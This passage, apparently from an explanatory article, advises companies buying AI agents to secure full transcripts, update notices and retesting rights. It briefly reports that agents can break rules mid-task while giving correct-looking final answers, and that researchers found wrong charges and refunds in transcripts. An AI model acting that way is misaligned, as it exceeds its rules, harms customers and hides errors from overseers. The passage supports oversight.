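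Before signing, a company buying an AI agent can also bargain for complete transcripts, notice of every update and the right to repeat its acceptance test, with a refund if the agent fails. Transcripts are especially important because a final answer can look correct even if the agent broke a rule along the way. The Princeton researchers relied on them to find wrong charges and refunds.
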